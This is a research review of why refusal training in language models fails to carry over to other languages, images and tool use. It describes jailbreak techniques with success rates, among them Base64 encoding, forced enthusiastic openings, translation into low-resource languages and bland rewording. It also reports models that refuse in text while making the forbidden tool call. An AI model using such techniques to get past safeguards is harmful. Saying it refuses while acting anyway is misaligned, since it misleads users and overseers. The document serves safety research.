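# Experiments that separate explanations of why safety training fails to transfer

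## Safety transfer failure and three explanations of it

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests. Most of this training and testing uses written conversations, usually in English. A safety transfer failure is a drop in safe behaviour when a model moves from the setting where it learned to refuse (the source setting) to a new one where it is still capable (the target setting). The target setting can be another language, a prompt that includes an image, or a deployment where the model can use tools by writing structured commands for other software to run.

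Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, logged a plain example with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A user wanted a patient's full record without filing an access request. The model wrote back that it could not do that, mentioned privacy law, and then rather undercut the refusal by offering to fetch the record once the user supplied a patient number. It did not wait for one. In the same turn it called the record-retrieval tool with a made-up number and with the option for protected health information switched on. (The researchers recorded the call and did not execute it.)

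In the extreme form, a model refuses a request in words and carries it out in the same turn. For their main result, Gupta and colleagues instead compared separate runs on matched prompts, which are versions of one request that keep its intent fixed and change only the feature under test. Here the feature was the presence of tools, though the wording changed somewhat too. In five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were present. This share, called the conditioned divergence, counts only requests that the model refused in the source setting (here, chat), so a low refusal rate does not inflate it. Larger and more commercial models have the problem too. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that each of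 them at least once refused in words while making the forbidden call. There were 219 such cases even under a system prompt that told the model to check authorisation first.

Safety training also transfers poorly across languages, even when no tools are involved. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on translated requests in 23 languages. The harmful refusal rate, the share of harmful requests refused, averaged 87.9% in languages with plenty of web text, such as English and Japanese, and 43.9% in languages with very little, such as Swahili and Khmer. The harmless refusal rate in the second group was 9.8%, so the models still answered most ordinary requests. The gap varies a lot by model (Qwen2.5 7B fell to 28.8%, Gemma 2 9B only to 70.3%) and persists in newer models.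 In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), Gemma 4 31B answered between 1.7% and 24.5% of harmful requests directly, depending on the language, with the highest rate in Igbo.

### How developers train refusal

In pretraining, a language model learns to assign probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a very large and varied collection of documents. It learns to refuse requests afterwards, usually in two steps.

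The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Developers show the model example conversations and adjust its weights to make the example answers more probable. For harmful requests, the example answer is a refusal. The second step, preference training, uses comparisons between better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to human judgements, have the language model generate answers, and raise the probability of those that score well. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they skip the reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The open recipe in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) uses supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

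These later stages use far less data than pretraining, and refusals make up a small part of it. The training set in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) has 2,000 examples, of which 200 concern safety. *FalseReject* (2025) describes a mix of 12,000 general examples and 1,300 safety ones. These are research recipes, and the big developers publish little about theirs, so the proportions are only a rough guide. The data can also be narrow by design. The OLMo 2 team tried removing all multilingual data from fine-tuning because it did not intend the model for multilingual use. A model can still pick up a working knowledge of other languages from stray pretraining text, but its training will have included few or no refusals in those languages.

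### Mismatched generalisation, and competing objectives

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, use that difference in breadth to explain why safety training fails to transfer. Mismatched generalisation, as they define it, occurs when an input lies outside the safety-training data but within the range pretraining covered. The model's abilities extend to such an input but its refusals do not, so it answers competently and without safety considerations.

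Wei and colleagues' main example was Base64, a standard way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. GPT-4 complied with 3% of 32 harmful test requests in plain English. When the researchers encoded the requests and asked for encoded answers, it complied with 34%. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not interpret the encoded text. The more capable model therefore had a vulnerability that the weaker one lacked, and the researchers concluded that making models bigger would not by itself remove such vulnerabilities and might create more.

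The researchers could not inspect the training data or weights of these commercial models, so their claim that safety training contained no Base64 is, as they acknowledge, a guess, though a very reasonable one. The explanation also leaves open whether the model fails to detect the harm in the new setting or detects it but does not refuse.

The same paper offers a rival explanation, competing objectives. Developers train one model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set the first two against the third. For example, the prompt can tell the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The model has learned to follow harmless-looking instructions, and a refusal would be very unlikely text after such an opening. GPT-4 complied with 22% of the test requests under this instruction, and with 6% when the prescribed opening was a bare greeting.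 Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective, since RLHF as OpenAI described it for an earlier model includes penalties for drifting from the pretrained model. They suggest that fully fixing the problem may require incorporating human values from pretraining onwards. Competing objectives explain transfer failure better in some settings than in others. Translating a request adds no pressure to comply, so it is hard to see what competing objectives would explain there, but tool use often does add such pressure. When Gupta and colleagues added a system prompt that encouraged tool use, the conditioned divergence of Mistral 7B rose from 25% to 49%, although in three of the five models such encouragement did not widen the gap.

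### Token-shallow alignment

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) attributes the weakness to the answer, not to the range of prompts. It calls alignment shallow when safety training has changed the pretrained model's probabilities mainly over the first few output tokens, enough to produce a stock refusal opening. This report calls it token-shallow alignment.

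A little arithmetic shows why training might settle for this. Write x for a harmful request, h₁ for the first token of a harmful answer and h₂₊ for the rest. Then

P(harmful answer | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂₊ | x, h₁).

Training can push the product to zero by driving only the first factor to zero. The second factor can stay at 1, in which case the model will finish any harmful answer that gets started. Neither training step does much to prevent this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates human-written answers, and nobody naturally writes an answer that begins with bomb-making instructions and then breaks off to refuse. In RLHF, the reward applies to answers the model itself writes. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one.

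Qi and colleagues looked for the effect using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution over next tokens is from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum over all tokens t of P(t) × log(P(t)/Q(t)), and it is zero when the two are identical. The divergence between the safety-trained and pretrained-only versions of Llama 2 and of Gemma was concentrated in the first few tokens of harmful answers.

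That work studied deliberate attacks and later fine-tuning, in English. Applying the idea to transfer failure requires the further assumption that the target setting changes how answers begin. This is plausible for tool use, where an answer may begin with a function name, leaving no place for "I cannot". It is less obvious for languages, because the model can begin with a refusal in Swahili if it has learned to.

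### Surface-cue triggering

The last explanation came from work on the opposite problem, models that refuse too much. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to build a weapon in Minecraft. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 70B fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to lexical overfitting. They think the model often follows a crude rule like "killing means refuse" instead of working out what the whole sentence asks. They suspect that such words appeared mostly in harmful requests during safety training, but they could not check this without access to the data.

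Surface-cue triggering is a broader version of this idea. It holds that the model refuses in response to a word, a format or a chat-template feature that accompanied harm in training, rather than the harm itself. If so, the model should answer a harmful request that lacks the cue, and translation, images and tool formats all remove cues. This prediction extrapolates from *XSTest*, which measured false refusals. *XSTest* also included 200 harmful questions, and Llama 2 refused practically all of them. But these questions were minimal edits of the harmless ones and kept most of the alarming words, so the result doesn't show how the model would respond to harmful requests in bland wording.

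These explanations come from papers published in 2023 and 2024, whose percentages describe models that developers have long since replaced. The explanations are also hard to tell apart by observing a model's behaviour, as the Base64 result shows. GPT-4's 34% came from encoding both the request and the answer. Encoding only the request gave 9% (three requests out of 32), and encoding only the answer gave 6%. Wei and colleagues took the added effect of encoding the answer as a sign that the answer's opening guides refusal, which is close to what Qi and colleagues proposed a year later. Surface-cue triggering would also predict the failure, because an encoded request contains no recognisable trigger word. All three explanations could also be true of the same model.

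### Why the choice of explanation matters

Each explanation calls for a different repair. If safety training covered too little, developers should widen it to the languages, images and tool formats that the model can handle. Wei and colleagues call this goal safety-capability parity, meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they guard. If alignment is token-shallow, training has to affect later parts of the answer too. Qi and colleagues did this with artificial examples that begin as a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal, which ordinary data collection would not produce. If surface cues are to blame, the model needs training that breaks the link between cue and harm, such as pairs of harmless and harmful requests that share the same alarming words. Another approach is to train only on the reasons for refusing, without the refusal statements. In *Refuse without Refusal*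 (2026), models trained this way gave fewer false refusals across safety sets of 256 to 2,048 examples.

A wrong diagnosis wastes work, and it can look like success. Suppose a developer mistakes the language gap for a coverage problem and adds ten thousand refusals in Swahili. If the cause was token-shallow alignment, the model may just learn to open with a Swahili refusal phrase. If the cause was reliance on surface cues, it may learn a list of Swahili trigger words. Either way, the model will score much higher on a benchmark of blunt Swahili requests, but the developer will have to repeat the work for Yoruba.

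### Terms for looking inside a model

Some of the tests that separate the explanations use only prompts and answers, while others require access to the model's internals. A language model processes its input in layers. At each token position, every layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

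A direction in that space can correspond to a property. Aziz and colleagues compute a harmfulness direction, v, by subtracting the average activation of many harmless prompts from that of many harmful ones and scaling the result to length one. A new prompt with activation h gets the score h·v, which measures how far it lies towards the harmful side. Averaging over refused and answered requests instead gives a refusal direction. These names are used inconsistently, so it is worth checking which prompts went into the averages. Gupta and colleagues also subtract harmless from harmful, but call the result a refusal direction. In their five models the two constructions gave similar but not identical directions (cosine similarity 0.69 to 0.86, where 1 means identical). In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), detecting harm and writing the refusal involved different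 directions in different layers.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. In the same multilingual model, a probe for the language of the prompt was right 99.6% of the time at the first layer, 40% at the eleventh (chance was 17%) and 96% by the eighteenth, which suggests that the middle layers largely drop the surface language. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, and ablation removes the direction. Patching replaces a value with the one measured in another run. For example, researchers can replace the harmfulness score in a tool-use run with the score from the matching chat run.

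AUC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It depends only on the order of the scores. If every Khmer prompt scored lower than its English counterpart by the same amount, the AUC within Khmer would equal the AUC within English, even if the harmful Khmer prompts scored too low for the model to refuse them. KL divergence is used to check for side effects, because ablating a direction should barely change next-token probabilities on harmless prompts. Gupta and colleagues applied the usual limit of 0.1 to the directions they had selected, and only the direction for Command R 7B passed.

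## What each explanation predicts

Refusing a harmful request takes roughly five steps. The model has to understand the content, recognize the harm, decide to refuse, write the opening tokens of a refusal, and keep refusing for the rest of the answer. When safety training fails to transfer, the model completes these steps in the source setting but fails at one of them in the target setting. The explanations differ mainly in which step fails.

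If the model can't understand the request, it has lost an ability, which doesn't count as a safety transfer failure. According to mismatched generalisation, the chain breaks at the second or third step. According to token-shallow alignment, it breaks at one of the last two, because safety training shaped the opening of the response and little after it. Surface-cue triggering adds a shortcut to the chain, in which a word or format feature triggers refusal directly, whether or not the model has recognised any harm.

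Competing objectives, the rival explanation from Wei and colleagues, also belongs at the third step. The model may recognise the harm, but the pressure to follow instructions outweighs it. In the model's internals, this would look much like a failure to act on recognised harm. The definitions do imply one difference. If competing objectives are to blame, removing the pressure, for example by deleting a system prompt that urges tool use, should restore refusal in the same setting.

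The chain is a simplification, but there is evidence that its most important distinction, between recognizing harm and deciding to refuse, is real. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined two token positions in three open chat models. At the last token of the user's request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last template token before the answer, they grouped mainly by whether the model refused. If models had only one signal for both steps, it would make no sense to ask which step had failed. The distinction between deciding to refuse and writing the refusal is less clear. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, adding the harmfulness direction in a single pass did not carry through to the output, but adding it again at every generated token produced refusals. That model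 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its refusals may form over more tokens than in an ordinary chat model.

### Two versions of mismatched generalisation

The definition of mismatched generalisation does not specify whether the model failed to recognise the harm (the recognition version) or recognised it but did not refuse (the action version).

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, support the recognition version. They argue that the refusal direction is much the same in every language, but that outside English the activations for harmful and harmless prompts are often too close together to trigger it. Aziz and colleagues argue for the action version, in which the information about harm is present but does not reliably lead to refusal. They call the two failures "observationally indistinguishable" from the answers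 alone.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal harmfulness score exceeds 6. (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, a study of refusal across 18 languages, model refusal as a threshold of this kind.) In English, harmful requests score 10 on average and harmless ones 2, with a standard deviation of 2 and a normal distribution. The model then refuses 98% of harmful requests. Two different things could happen when someone translates the requests into Khmer:

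- Harmful requests drop to an average of 4, and harmless ones stay at 2. The model refuses 16% of harmful requests, and the AUC falls from above 0.99 to 0.76.
- Every score drops by 6, so harmful requests average 4 and harmless ones −4. The model again refuses 16% of harmful requests, but the AUC hasn't moved.

The refusal rate on harmless requests would be about 2% in the first case and practically zero in the second. Most test sets are too small to show this difference, so telling the cases apart requires looking at the scores.

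The second case is hard to classify. Aziz and colleagues count a downward shift like this as an action failure because the scores still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but one could also say that the model registers less harm in Khmer. Patching in the English scores would restore refusal in both cases. In a purer action failure, harmful Khmer requests would still score 10, but the model would answer them anyway because its refusal threshold had risen or because the score no longer affected the decision. Patching in the English score would then have no effect.

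Scores can separate harmful inputs from harmless ones and still fall below the threshold, which Ifebi and colleagues call subthreshold activation. Anyone running the experiment should therefore say beforehand whether separation or a high enough score counts as recognition. The predictions below follow Aziz and colleagues, who count harm as registered if the scores still separate it.

### Why a fall in refusal settles nothing

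Every explanation predicts that refusal will fall in the target setting, since this is the fact they were all meant to explain. In terms of odds, for two explanations A and B and an observation E,

odds of A over B after seeing E = odds before × P(E | A) / P(E | B).

If both explanations make a fall in refusals nearly certain, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and observing the fall barely changes the odds between them. Someone who thought surface cues twice as likely as mismatched generalisation should still think so after seeing the refusal rate drop from 90% to 40% in Swahili.

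The size of the fall doesn't do much to separate the explanations either, because none of them predicts how large it should be. The fact that refusal tends to be worse in languages with less web text doesn't separate them much more, although people often take it as a sign of poor coverage. A model trained on little Swahili has seen few Swahili refusals, but it has also had little chance to learn to link Swahili trigger words to refusal, or to start an answer with a refusal in Swahili.

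### The extra assumption in token-shallow alignment

A further problem with token-shallow alignment is that it doesn't by itself predict a gap between settings. In the two-factor formula given earlier, the second factor (the chance that a harmful answer continues once begun) is high in both English chat and Swahili. Harmful answers become more common in Swahili only if the first factor, the chance of a harmful opening, rises, and the theory doesn't explain why it should.

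Shallowness can make a transfer failure much more damaging without being the reason two settings differ, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of a harmful opening is 0.02 in chat and 0.5 when tools are present, and the chance of continuing from a harmful opening is 0.9 in both. Then 1.8% of answers are harmful in chat and 45% with tools. If better training lowers the chance of continuing to 0.1, those figures fall to 0.2% and 5%. The rate with tools is still 25 times the rate in chat, but the gap has shrunk from 43 percentage points to under 5.

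Qi and colleagues applied their idea to attacks that clearly bypass the model's usual opening. An attacker can write the start of the answer, sample many answers until one has a harmful opening, or fine-tune the model so that it no longer opens as it usually does. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives theoretical conditions under which supervised fine-tuning and DPO keep changing the model's predictions for the early tokens of an answer but leave its predictions for later tokens close to those of the base model (the model before safety training).

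In a transfer failure, the target setting itself has to cause the change in how answers begin. A tool format can do this directly, but with languages there are two possible causes. The model may never have learned how to begin a refusal in Swahili, or an earlier step may have failed, so nothing triggered a refusal. In the second case, token-shallow alignment explains only why the model didn't correct the mistake later in the answer.

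This explanation predicts that the gap should disappear if researchers make the answer begin the same way in both settings, because only the first factor differed. Any remaining gap needs another explanation.

### Where the predictions differ

The table lists six observations. Italics mark predictions that a paper states, at least in substance; the others follow from the definitions. Cells in the same row with the same dagger contain the same prediction on the point that the observation tests.

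| Observation | Recognition version | Action version | Token-shallow alignment | Surface-cue triggering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts with alarming words, source setting | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | *Often refused* |
| Harmful prompts without alarming words, source setting | Refused † | Refused † | Refused † | *Often answered* |
| Can harm be read from activations where refusal fails? | *No, or only weakly* | *Yes* † | Yes † | Either |
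| Where does the trained model differ from its base on harmful answers? | Source: any position. Target: nowhere † | Source: any position. Target: nowhere † | *Source: first few tokens.* Target: nowhere | Any position, but only when the cue is present |
| Refusal as the shift grows | Gradual or sharp fall † | Gradual or *sharp* fall † | Step where the opening changes | Step where a cue disappears; gradual if there are many cues |
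| Extra training that closes the gap | *Broad coverage of the target setting* † | *A little target-setting data to recalibrate* † | *Harmful answers that turn into refusals*; source setting is enough ‡ | *Prompts that separate cue from harm*; source setting is enough ‡ |

**Wording.** The first two rows isolate surface cues. Röttger and colleagues state the prediction about harmless prompts. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism for it in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. Safety training pairs the whole of a harmful request with a refusal, including its harmless parts. In their example, training on a request for help making a fake testimonial video can tie refusal to asking for help and to creating a video, as well as to the deception. They therefore expect models to refuse harmless requests less often when the wording is less like these training examples. Their account also implies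 that a test built only from alarming words can miss many of the cues.

The second row better separates the explanations, because all the others predict that the model will refuse when the prompt is still in English chat. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) defends the strongest form of the opposite prediction, that even models with good safety scores answer most harmful requests in English once the alarming language is removed. A positive result in either row shows that the model relies on cues, but does not fully establish that cues explain the gap between settings. If they do, failures in the target setting should occur where cues are missing, and putting a cue back should restore some refusals.

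The third row, on activations, separates the two versions of mismatched generalisation, and both predictions come directly from the papers. Token-shallow alignment makes the same prediction as the action version, because if only the opening of the answer has changed, the model's activations should register the harm as usual. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers some support for this, reporting that a model's internal signal about harm stays readable far into an answer if researchers insert the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn and read the activations there.

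If surface cues trigger refusal, a probe for harm could succeed or fail. It will succeed if the model still represents the harm but refuses only when a cue is present. This fits Zhao and colleagues' observation that harmless prompts which models wrongly refused still looked harmless in the activations. However, the probe may have learned to detect alarming vocabulary in English instead of harm. It would then fail wherever the vocabulary changed, and the result would look like a recognition failure. Training the probe on harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording makes this mistake less likely.

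**Position in the answer.** For token-shallow alignment, the source-setting half of the fourth row is the KL pattern that Qi and colleagues reported. The target-setting half is a deduction, and a rather unhelpful one. Wherever refusal fails, for whatever reason, the trained model should behave much like its base model on harmful requests. (Much like, and not exactly like, because training also taught it to chat. One would have to subtract the divergence found on harmless requests.)

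The row also assumes a model that starts answering at once. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess the conversation before it commits to a reply. The divergence that training caused in this model was spread over the assessment, peaked around the token that recorded the decision, and then faded, so checking only the first few tokens of the output would miss the peak.

**Shape of the curve.** The same steady fall in scores can make refusal decline gradually or drop suddenly, so the shape of the curve doesn't show whether the cause is a missing cue or poor coverage. In the earlier example, if the average score of harmful requests falls from 10 to 8, 6 and 4, refusal declines fairly gently, from 98% to 84%, 50% and 16%. If the requests resemble each other more closely, with a standard deviation of 0.5, refusal drops suddenly over the same scores, with rates of practically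 100%, 100%, 50% and 0%.

The point at which refusal drops is more informative than how steeply it drops. Ifebi and colleagues interpret an abrupt drop in refusal between two groups of languages as a sign of a threshold, which fits a harm signal that weakens steadily. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, find that single words raise or lower refusal by amounts that range from small to large, so removing a prompt's cues one at a time could produce a smooth decline. If refusal falls exactly when the answer has to begin with a function name, and nothing else changed at that step, token-shallow alignment gains support. A drop after deleting one harmless word would support the explanation based on cues.

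**Extra training.** Training on refusals from the target setting is the natural fix, but it is also the least informative, because it could raise the harmful refusal rate under any of the explanations. The two versions of mismatched generalisation predict that different amounts of data are needed. If the harm signal is missing in Khmer, the model has to learn it, but if the signal is only shifted, a few examples may be enough to correct the shift. Aziz and colleagues make the second prediction, and suggest adjusting activations instead of retraining.

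Training that contains nothing from the target setting separates the explanations better. English examples that start as harmful answers and turn into refusals should narrow the Swahili gap if alignment is token-shallow, but should do little if the model doesn't recognize harm in Swahili. English examples that break the link between cue and harm should help if the gap comes from relying on cues. These predictions are deductions, because Qi and colleagues proposed the first remedy for attacks, while Röttger and colleagues and Xue and colleagues proposed the second for false refusals. Harmless prompts that contain the cue teach a model when not to refuse, but only harmful prompts without the cue can teach it to refuse when the cue is absent, so the second remedy needs both to improve transfer.

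### When several explanations are true

The explanations in the table's columns can overlap. Mismatched generalisation concerns the range of the training data, while surface-cue triggering concerns the rule the model learned from that data. A model that learned to refuse when it sees certain words has generalised badly, and the cue explanation describes how. Wei and colleagues' examples of mismatched generalisation include replacing a sensitive word with a synonym, which is a clear case of removing a surface cue. They also include asking for the answer as JSON (a structured data format), which changes the answer's opening tokens and so fits token-shallow alignment too.

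Someone could therefore defend mismatched generalisation against any result in the second row by saying that bland wording was also outside the training data. That defence is fair, but if every failure is taken to show that safety training didn't cover the input, no result could count against the explanation. It becomes testable again if its defenders specify in advance which inputs are covered, for example English chat in any wording, but not Swahili.

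Token-shallow alignment overlaps with the other explanations in a different way, because it worsens the failures they describe. It may also share a cause with reliance on surface cues. According to *Refuse without Refusal*, formulaic openings in safety answers can make a model more sensitive to superficial features of the prompt, even when those openings contain no refusal. Training on thousands of near-identical refusals might therefore cause both problems.

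The causes can also vary between settings and models. Ifebi and colleagues sort failures into upstream ones (the harm signal is too weak), downstream ones (the signal is there but refusal doesn't follow) and mixtures. They argue that translating a prompt and spelling it out in a foreign script make refusal fail for different reasons. Aziz and colleagues find a different mix of failures in each of their three models. A sensible experiment may therefore estimate how much each cause contributes instead of identifying a single cause.

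The chain suggests a way to count these failures. Restoring one step to its English value brings back refusal only if all the later steps still work. Suppose a model refuses 100 requests in English but answers them in Swahili. Patching in the English harmfulness score restores 55 refusals, and patching in the English refusal signal restores the same 55 plus 30 more. Then 55 failures arose at or before the step that registers harm, 30 arose between that step and the decision to refuse, and 15 arose later or in some form that the patches didn't capture. By this count, the downward shift in the Khmer example belongs in the first group, although Aziz and colleagues would call it an action failure.

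These shares are reliable only if each request has one break. A request might have both a harm score that is too low and a tool format that displaces the refusal phrase. Patching the score alone would not restore the refusal, so the count would miss the first break and attribute the failure to the second. Repairs at the end of the chain have the opposite problem, because they work almost regardless of the cause. Qi and colleagues found that even base models with no safety training usually continue a refusal when given its first few words. If starting the answer with a Swahili refusal phrase makes the rest of it safe, that is little evidence about why the model didn't write the phrase itself.

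## Confirming that refusal, and not ability, was lost

The predictions in the table apply only to a real safety transfer failure. A refusal rate can also fall because a translation changed the request, because of chance, or because the scoring method works badly in Swahili. Conversely, a model that can't follow Swahili may look safe because it will write little that is harmful in it. The checks below need only prompts and answers, so it makes sense to run them before experiments that require access to the model's internals.

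### Building matched prompts

Translating a harmful request can easily change the harm. One wrong verb can turn a question about poisoning someone into a question about treating them. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested whether models would fetch a web page to help with a harmful request, and used two other models to compare 296 translated requests with their English originals. Between 86.5% and 100% passed, depending on the judge and the language. On the full set, models called the retrieval tool 27.5 percentage points more often in Igbo than in English. When the researchers kept only the translations that passed the strictest filter, the gap was still 23.3 points, so bad translation probably explains little of it. The size of the effect depended on the translator, and the researchers found no native speakers to check whether the requests sounded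 like something a person would ask.

In the same experiment, translating only the system prompt and tool descriptions raised harmful tool calls by 5.8 to 12.1 points in four commercial models. A report of a language gap should therefore list which parts of the context changed. For requests rendered as images, a simple check is to have the model transcribe the image in a separate run.

Chat and tool prompts are harder to match. Gupta and colleagues named specific tools in their tool prompts but not in their chat prompts. Cartagena and Teixeira measured the effect of naming tools by writing each request twice, once naming the tool and once giving only the goal. Under a neutral system prompt, the difference was significant only for GPT-5.2. Naming the tool raised that model's forbidden calls by 21 to 29 points in three subject areas and lowered them by 19 points in human resources.

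Even with perfect wording, the chat and agent versions of a request would differ in other ways. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that an agent (a model connected to tools and to software that feeds it information) has different inputs, possible actions and internal processing from a chat model. They conclude that a model's answers about a described situation are poor evidence of what an agent would do in it. The chat half of a matched pair should therefore ask for the harmful thing itself, rather than ask what the model would do if someone requested it.

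### Harmful and harmless refusals together

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones in English, but only 45% of harmful requests in Swahili. That drop alone doesn't show whether the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in Swahili. If it refuses 3% of harmless ones, it still does, but it has become much more permissive. If it refuses 45% of harmless ones, its refusals no longer depend on harm and may just be responses to the language.

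Harmless requests are most useful as a control when the model accepts only some of them. In the web-retrieval experiment, four commercial models called the tool for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but their call rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. This suggests that the models were less selective in Igbo. However, the harmless rate could hardly rise further, so a general increase in willingness to call tools would barely have changed it.

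### Ability in the target setting

A low harmless refusal rate shows that the model answers, but its answers may be useless. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young distinguish a capability, something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, from a propensity, its tendency to do it. Safety transfer failure is a change in propensity, so the experimenter has to show that the capability survived. That takes harmless tasks of the same form and difficulty, scored for success, and a test of whether the model understands the harmful requests. (Training experiments need a similar control, so that a safer model isn't simply a less able one.)

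*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* shows how, without these checks, a loss of ability can look like an improvement in safety. Among runs in which four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters called the tool, harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. But when asked to summarise each request's goal in English, the models succeeded for 99.2% of the English requests and only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the other four languages. An automated audit estimated that refusals stayed at about a quarter of answers, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. With copyright requests left out, the harm rate barely changed on requests the models had understood (67.9% to 71.0%) and fell on those they had not (63.8% to 53.7%). No human checked the audit's labels, but its results agree with those of the summary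 test.

In another study of small models, Aziz and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests to rule out a general loss of instruction-following. The low rate they found rules out blanket refusal, but it doesn't show that the answers were competent.

In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score safe actions separately from failures to do anything useful. They collected 700 moments when the next action decides whether something goes wrong, all from real use of more than 130 Chinese phone apps. The agent sees the user's instruction, the recent history and the screen, and proposes an action. In one case, the user wants to download a song and a paid subscription page appears. Asking the user before paying counts as safe, and tapping the subscribe button counts as unsafe. An action that matches neither the safe nor the unsafe reference action, such as tapping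 elsewhere, counts as a failure to do anything useful. The table gives results for five of the eight agents on the 684 moments that a program could score.

| Agent | Safe | Unsafe | Nothing useful | Safe ÷ (safe + unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 31.4% |
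| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 20.2% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |

AutoGLM 9B had the second-lowest unsafe rate of the eight agents, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it mostly failed to act. The last column corrects for this, though it compares agents on different moments, and the few in which AutoGLM acted were probably easier. Across the eight agents, ability on ordinary phone tasks correlated strongly with taking any relevant action (0.91) and weakly with choosing the safe one (0.24).

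Tang and colleagues also removed the screenshots from 200 of the moments. On average across five models, failures to do anything useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, and unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%. Hiding the screen would therefore have looked like a large safety gain on a benchmark that counted only harm.

In another test, they translated the instructions into English and left the screens in Chinese. GPT-5.5's unsafe rate rose from 9.0% to 20.0%, while its useless actions stayed at about 37%. This fits a failure of safety transfer, in which safe choices become unsafe ones and ability holds steady. (English was the target setting here, so the language with the most web text isn't always the safer one.) Kimi 2.5's unsafe rate fell from 25.5% to 20.0%, but its useless actions rose from 41.5% to 51.0%, so the fall isn't good evidence of caution.

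The third category mixes inability with sensible actions that match neither reference. When Tang and colleagues gave credit for one such action, asking the user for confirmation, safe rates rose by at most 4.8 points.

### When the text refuses and the tool call goes ahead

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5 in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law. Each field had simulated tools and seven harmful scenarios, five of which used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training). Cartagena and Teixeira varied the system prompt, the wording and the monitoring of tool calls, and ran every combination three times, which gave 17,420 usable runs, including harmless controls. One program checked for forbidden tool calls, and another searched the final message for refusal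 phrases.

In this experiment, models refused in text but still made the forbidden tool call in the 219 cases mentioned earlier. The share of all text refusals with this mismatch ranged from 1.0% for Claude under the cautionary prompt to 79.3% (211 of 266) for GPT-5.2 when the system prompt encouraged tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reproduced the mismatch in open models with plain harmful requests, so it doesn't depend on jailbreak wording.

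Two features of the design limit what these cases say about transfer. There was no chat-only condition, so the cases show words and actions diverging within a run but can't show that a refusal disappears when tools are added. The final message also comes after the tool calls, so a model might look up a patient's record, realise what it has, and decline to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira reasonably reply that in a real deployment the query would already have gone through. But the order matters for diagnosis, because a model that recognises harm only after seeing the data has a different problem from one that recognises it beforehand and acts anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira also think exploration is unlikely in the 167 cases with a single forbidden call, but one look-up followed by a refusal is what exploration would look like.

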